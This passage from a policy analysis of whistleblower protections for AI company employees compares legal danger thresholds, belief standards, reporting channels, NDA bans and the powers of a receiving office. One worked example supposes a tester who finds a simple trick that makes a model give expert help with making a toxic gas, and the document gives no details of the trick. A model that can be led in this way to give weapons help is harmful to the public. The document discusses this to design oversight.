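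A narrow definition of who is covered can leave many whistleblowers unprotected, as happened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covered contractors' employees.

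An AI developer cannot dismiss an outside tester, but it can cut off her access or pressure her employer to take her off the project, so the clause forbids retaliation by anyone, not only by employers. It also covers relatives because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, both partners in a San Francisco Bay Area couple often work in AI.

Sayidali and colleagues are also concerned about independent researchers who test public models uninvited and risk a lawsuit or a blocked account. Neither the model clause nor the amendment for people with written agreements would cover them. They need protection for honest security research, which raises different questions, such as how far an outsider may go in attacking a company's system.

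### How should the law define a danger that breaks no law?

Lawmakers have several tests to choose from. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, collect examples of the first three in the table.

| Test | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous safety or security condition | Federal railway law | Covers almost any real hazard | Gives little guidance on how serious a hazard in software has to be |
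| Substantial risk to public safety or security | A 2025 Colorado bill | Applies even if the developer has obeyed every law | No body of court decisions to guide employees |
| Substantial and specific danger | Law for US federal employees; Illinois | Decades of court decisions | May exclude grave but unlikely harm |
| Failure to respond appropriately to such a danger | S. 1792 | Gives the company a chance to act | The employee may have to prove two things |
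| Numerical threshold | SB 53 | Concentrates on the gravest dangers | Hard to calculate |

LawAI prefers a threshold of "substantial and specific danger", as do Sayidali and colleagues. Ganz and Koch would ideally cover all dangers to public health and safety, but accept a threshold like SB 53's as a minimum.

The best guide to what "substantial and specific" means is the case of Teresa Chambers, who ran the United States Park Police. In 2003 she told the Washington Post and a congressional aide that her force's budget was too small to keep people safe. The government dismissed her in 2004. An appeals board treated her warning as a policy disagreement on which reasonable people could differ.

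In the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the judges held that the board had used the wrong test, because a policy decision can also create a danger. This would help AI employees, since a company will often describe a risky release as a business judgment. The court listed three factors:

- **Likelihood.** The law does not protect a warning about harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions".
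- **Timing.** Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **Gravity.** The worse the possible consequences, the more substantial the danger.

The court also quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. The law would protect a nuclear engineer who warned that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the environmental regulator who complained in general terms that the agency was doing too little.

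A danger need not be catastrophic for a report of it to be protected. According to *Court backs prominent whistleblower*, the same court later found that Chambers was protected for telling the newspaper about an increase in traffic accidents on a parkway. The case then returned to the MSPB, whose order in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* cancelled her dismissal more than five years after it happened. These rulings concern federal employees, and judges applying a new AI law could follow them but would not have to.

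### One danger under two tests

Suppose a safety tester in California finds a simple trick that makes her company's new model give expert-level help with making a toxic gas. The company will release the model in two weeks, and no law forbids the release. She estimates a 2% chance that someone will use the model in an attack during the first year. Such an attack would kill or seriously injure 40 people and do little damage to property.

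SB 53 would not protect her report even if an attack were certain, because California's *Labor Code section 1107* sets a threshold of more than 50 people and the attack would fall short of it.

She would have a good case under "substantial and specific danger". She can name the model, the trick and the weapon. The release is near, and people could die. Likelihood is her weak point, because the company would argue that a 2% chance makes an attack improbable. She could reply that the safeguard fails every time she uses the trick. The nuclear engineer in the Senate's example would not have had to show that a meltdown was likely, either.

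The table changes her estimates to show how the tests differ. The average is the chance of an attack multiplied by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure.

| Version | Chance of an attack | People harmed in an attack | Average | More than 50? | Substantial and specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 40 | 0.8 | No | Probably |
| Likelier attack | 50% | 40 | 20 | No | Yes |
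| Slightly larger attack | 2% | 60 | 1.2 | Yes | Probably |
| Rare disaster | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | Yes | Doubtful |

A numerical threshold would exclude a report about the likelier attack, which would harm 20 people on average, but allow one about the slightly larger attack, which would harm 1.2 on average. It is hard to see why a government would want only the second report.

A numerical estimate does not provide much certainty, either. If the tester thinks one attack in four would harm more than 50 people, the chance of an attack that large is a quarter of 2%, or 0.5%. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm but does not specify whether 0.5% is material.

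The other test works poorly for rare disasters. A 0.1% chance of 10,000 casualties is a very serious risk, but a court that followed *Chambers* closely might call it improbable and refuse protection. Sayidali and colleagues are right that courts have not required a catastrophe, but they do not discuss this problem. California's SB 53 does not avoid it, because the text on FindLaw requires both a catastrophic risk and a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from that risk.

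The model clause therefore requires courts to weigh likelihood and gravity together. A small chance of a very large disaster could then qualify. The word "specific" means an employee would have to point to a particular system and explain, from a test result or other evidence, how it could cause the harm. Otherwise, someone could claim protection for any fear, however far-fetched, by imagining a large enough disaster.

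A threshold could spare officials from reading hundreds of minor complaints, but the Office could instead use a number to decide which reports to read first, so that an employee's job doesn't depend on her estimate.

SB 53 also covers only harm that happens in certain ways. LawAI, writing about an earlier draft, gives the example of a model that helps terrorists build and use conventional explosives, which the enacted law does not list either. Under the single-incident rule, a model that gave thousands of patients bad medical advice could kill hundreds of them, one at a time, without meeting the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The model clause has neither limit.

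S. 1792 avoids these problems, and the Institute for Law & AI considers that the bill meets almost all of its design criteria. But the bill also requires a "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete this phrase because an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could also cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. The phrase encourages people to let their company fix a problem first, but a right to report internally does that with less risk to the employee.

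### What must the person believe?

LawAI would protect employees who report a concern in "good faith", meaning they honestly believe it. Ganz and Koch prefer to require a reasonable belief, judged by what someone with similar expertise would think in the same situation. An honest-belief test would protect more early warnings, including some with little evidence, while a reasonable-belief test gives companies some protection from careless accusations. Taking expertise into account keeps the reasonable-belief test fair, because a court would expect more from a weapons specialist than from a billing engineer who found an alarming file.

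Employers may worry that staff will use reports as leverage in workplace disputes. An engineer who expects to lose her job on Friday could report a danger on Thursday and then claim that the company dismissed her for it. Ganz and Koch want courts to presume retaliation whenever a company acts against someone within 90 days of a report, which would make this more tempting.

The company could rebut the presumption with evidence that it had decided to dismiss her before she reported. But a manager who had never written down his reasons might lose a case he deserved to win, so the model clause leaves out the presumption. The California rule on the burden of proof would already help employees a good deal.

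It is better to penalise lying than to check an employee's motive, which would bring back the problem with "good faith" in Article 33. UNODC's toolkit withdraws protection from people who knowingly report false information. It also makes such a report an offence if the person meant to harm someone or gain an undue advantage. UNODC warns that heavy penalties could frighten honest reporters, so the penalties for false reports should be proportionate to those for retaliation.

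### Who can receive the report?

LawAI differs from Ganz and Koch most on who should receive reports. LawAI is open to protecting only reports to one secure government office, while Ganz and Koch would let people choose among managers, regulators, prosecutors and members of Congress.

A single office is easy to find and makes leaks less likely, but an employee would have nowhere else to go if it were slow or under political pressure. As a compromise, the model clause lets her tell any responsible authority about the danger, but lets her give the most hazardous material only to the Office. A prosecutor or a member of Congress can understand that an AI model helps people make a toxic gas without seeing the recipe.

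Some companies may fear that staff will become less candid if any message could reach a regulator. The clause limits this harm because reports to authorities are confidential, and a stray remark in a chat rarely shows a substantial and specific danger. The clause may also make safety staff more candid, because a tester who writes a blunt memo to her manager has already made a protected report. Ganz and Koch want laws to state that such "duty speech" is protected, because employers may argue that the tester was only doing her job. Nobody has measured whether the gain or the loss in candor would be larger at an AI company.

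Proposals also differ on whether the law should protect employees who go public. In the PDF of their guide, Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. In the web version, also from July 2026, they write that an excellent law would protect it, at least for imminent and material dangers. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting it when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent.

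There is some precedent for protecting public disclosure, since Chambers won protection for what she told a newspaper, although she was a federal employee. The stronger objection is that publication could spread hazardous information. The model clause therefore lets a person publish only after the Office has missed a deadline, and gives no immunity for publishing secrets. The tester could announce that the AI model gives dangerous help with a toxic gas, but not how to obtain that help. The clause is narrower than what Gitau and colleagues want. It would be too narrow if the Office replied on time but did nothing useful, and a legislature that distrusted its own officials might prefer the broader version.

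### Which treatment and contracts should the law forbid?

Article 33 does not define "unjustified treatment," so employees have to guess what a court will include. A list of prohibited forms of retaliation would make the main risks clear, as long as it did not exclude other forms.

The list should include equity because it is such a large part of pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. They note that a California court has held that stock options are not wages, and they would add equity to the bill's definition of back pay.

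Sayidali and colleagues want the law to name the cancellation of equity as retaliation. They also point out that staff at unlisted companies often depend on share sales organised by the company. The company could leave a whistleblower's shares untouched but exclude her from every sale, so the proposed clause also covers the chance to sell.

Immigration status matters for similar reasons. Many AI researchers in the United States have visas that depend on their employer, so a researcher who loses her job may also have to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. She would need documents showing that she had reported a problem and that her employer had then acted against her. The protection has to start before she wins her case, because she may otherwise have to leave long before a court decides.

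LawAI suggests that making silencing agreements unenforceable may be less controversial than banning them. Sayidali and colleagues think unenforceability comes too late. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when no court would enforce them.

A ban is therefore better, and companies can easily comply by adding a sentence to their contracts that permits protected reports. The ban also needs an enforcer. Companies still write agreements that restrict reporting, even though the SEC brought a record number of cases under its similar rule in fiscal 2024, including one that led to an $18 million penalty.

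The most serious objection to overriding NDAs is that secrets could reach competitors or foreign states. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a rival's employee and get the rival's model weights from her. The model clause would not protect that disclosure, because a competitor is neither a public authority nor a lawyer. An employee who gave the Office an entire code base to prove one failed test could also lose her immunity, since her report would not reasonably require it.

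The clause could even help keep secrets safe. An engineer who found that foreign spies could easily steal her company's model weights could report this as a danger to national security, whereas without protection she might say nothing.

### What does the receiving authority need?

The authority needs people who can understand a test record. Ganz and Koch recommend that it have technical AI experts or ready access to them. A small permanent team could judge which reports are urgent and hire outside evaluators for the rest.

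The Office also needs to store what it receives securely, because a collection of secrets and dangerous test results from every leading developer would attract foreign spies. It should take only what it needs, keep the most hazardous files offline, record who opens them, and inspect model weights on the company's own premises where it can. LawAI recommends an agency with experience of handling AI security information, and suggested the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security if that agency continued to collect reports from developers.

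Even with good staff and secure storage, the new Office would achieve little without the power to act. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. At a minimum, the new Office should be able to demand records, interview staff and order an independent test. A legislature would have to decide in a separate law whether the Office could also delay a release. An office that can only investigate is still useful, because its findings could persuade a company or a minister to act.

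Finally, the Office has to reply. Ganz and Koch believe that people stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to happen if they report. The clause borrows the EU's 7-day and 3-month deadlines and adds a 3-day limit for imminent harm. In 3 days, the Office could probably only read the report, call the company and decide whether to order a test.

The Office should also publish how many reports it receives and what happens to them. It can do this safely by following California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, which requires the Attorney General's annual summary of whistleblower reports to leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or a reporter's confidentiality.

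### What can a national law do for employees abroad?

The model clause would protect people who work in the country that adopts it, whatever their nationality, but its effect elsewhere would be much weaker. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's protections cover only employees whose contracts are governed by California law. S. 1792 does not mention work abroad, and American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.

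A legislature could forbid any company that does business in its country to retaliate against staff anywhere. Suppose a tester in Singapore works for a subsidiary of a Californian company and reports a danger to an American office. If the subsidiary dismissed her, an American court could fine the parent company and refuse to enforce her NDA. But it would struggle to get her job back, and it could not stop a court in Singapore from enforcing the NDA there. A foreign developer with no business in the United States could ignore the American law.

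The Office could still accept her report and keep her name secret, even without any power over her employer. But the report could still be illegal in her own country, because sending a company's technical secrets to a foreign government can be a crime. The Office should therefore tell people abroad to get local legal advice before they send any files. She would be properly protected only if her own country also treated a report to the American office as a protected disclosure.
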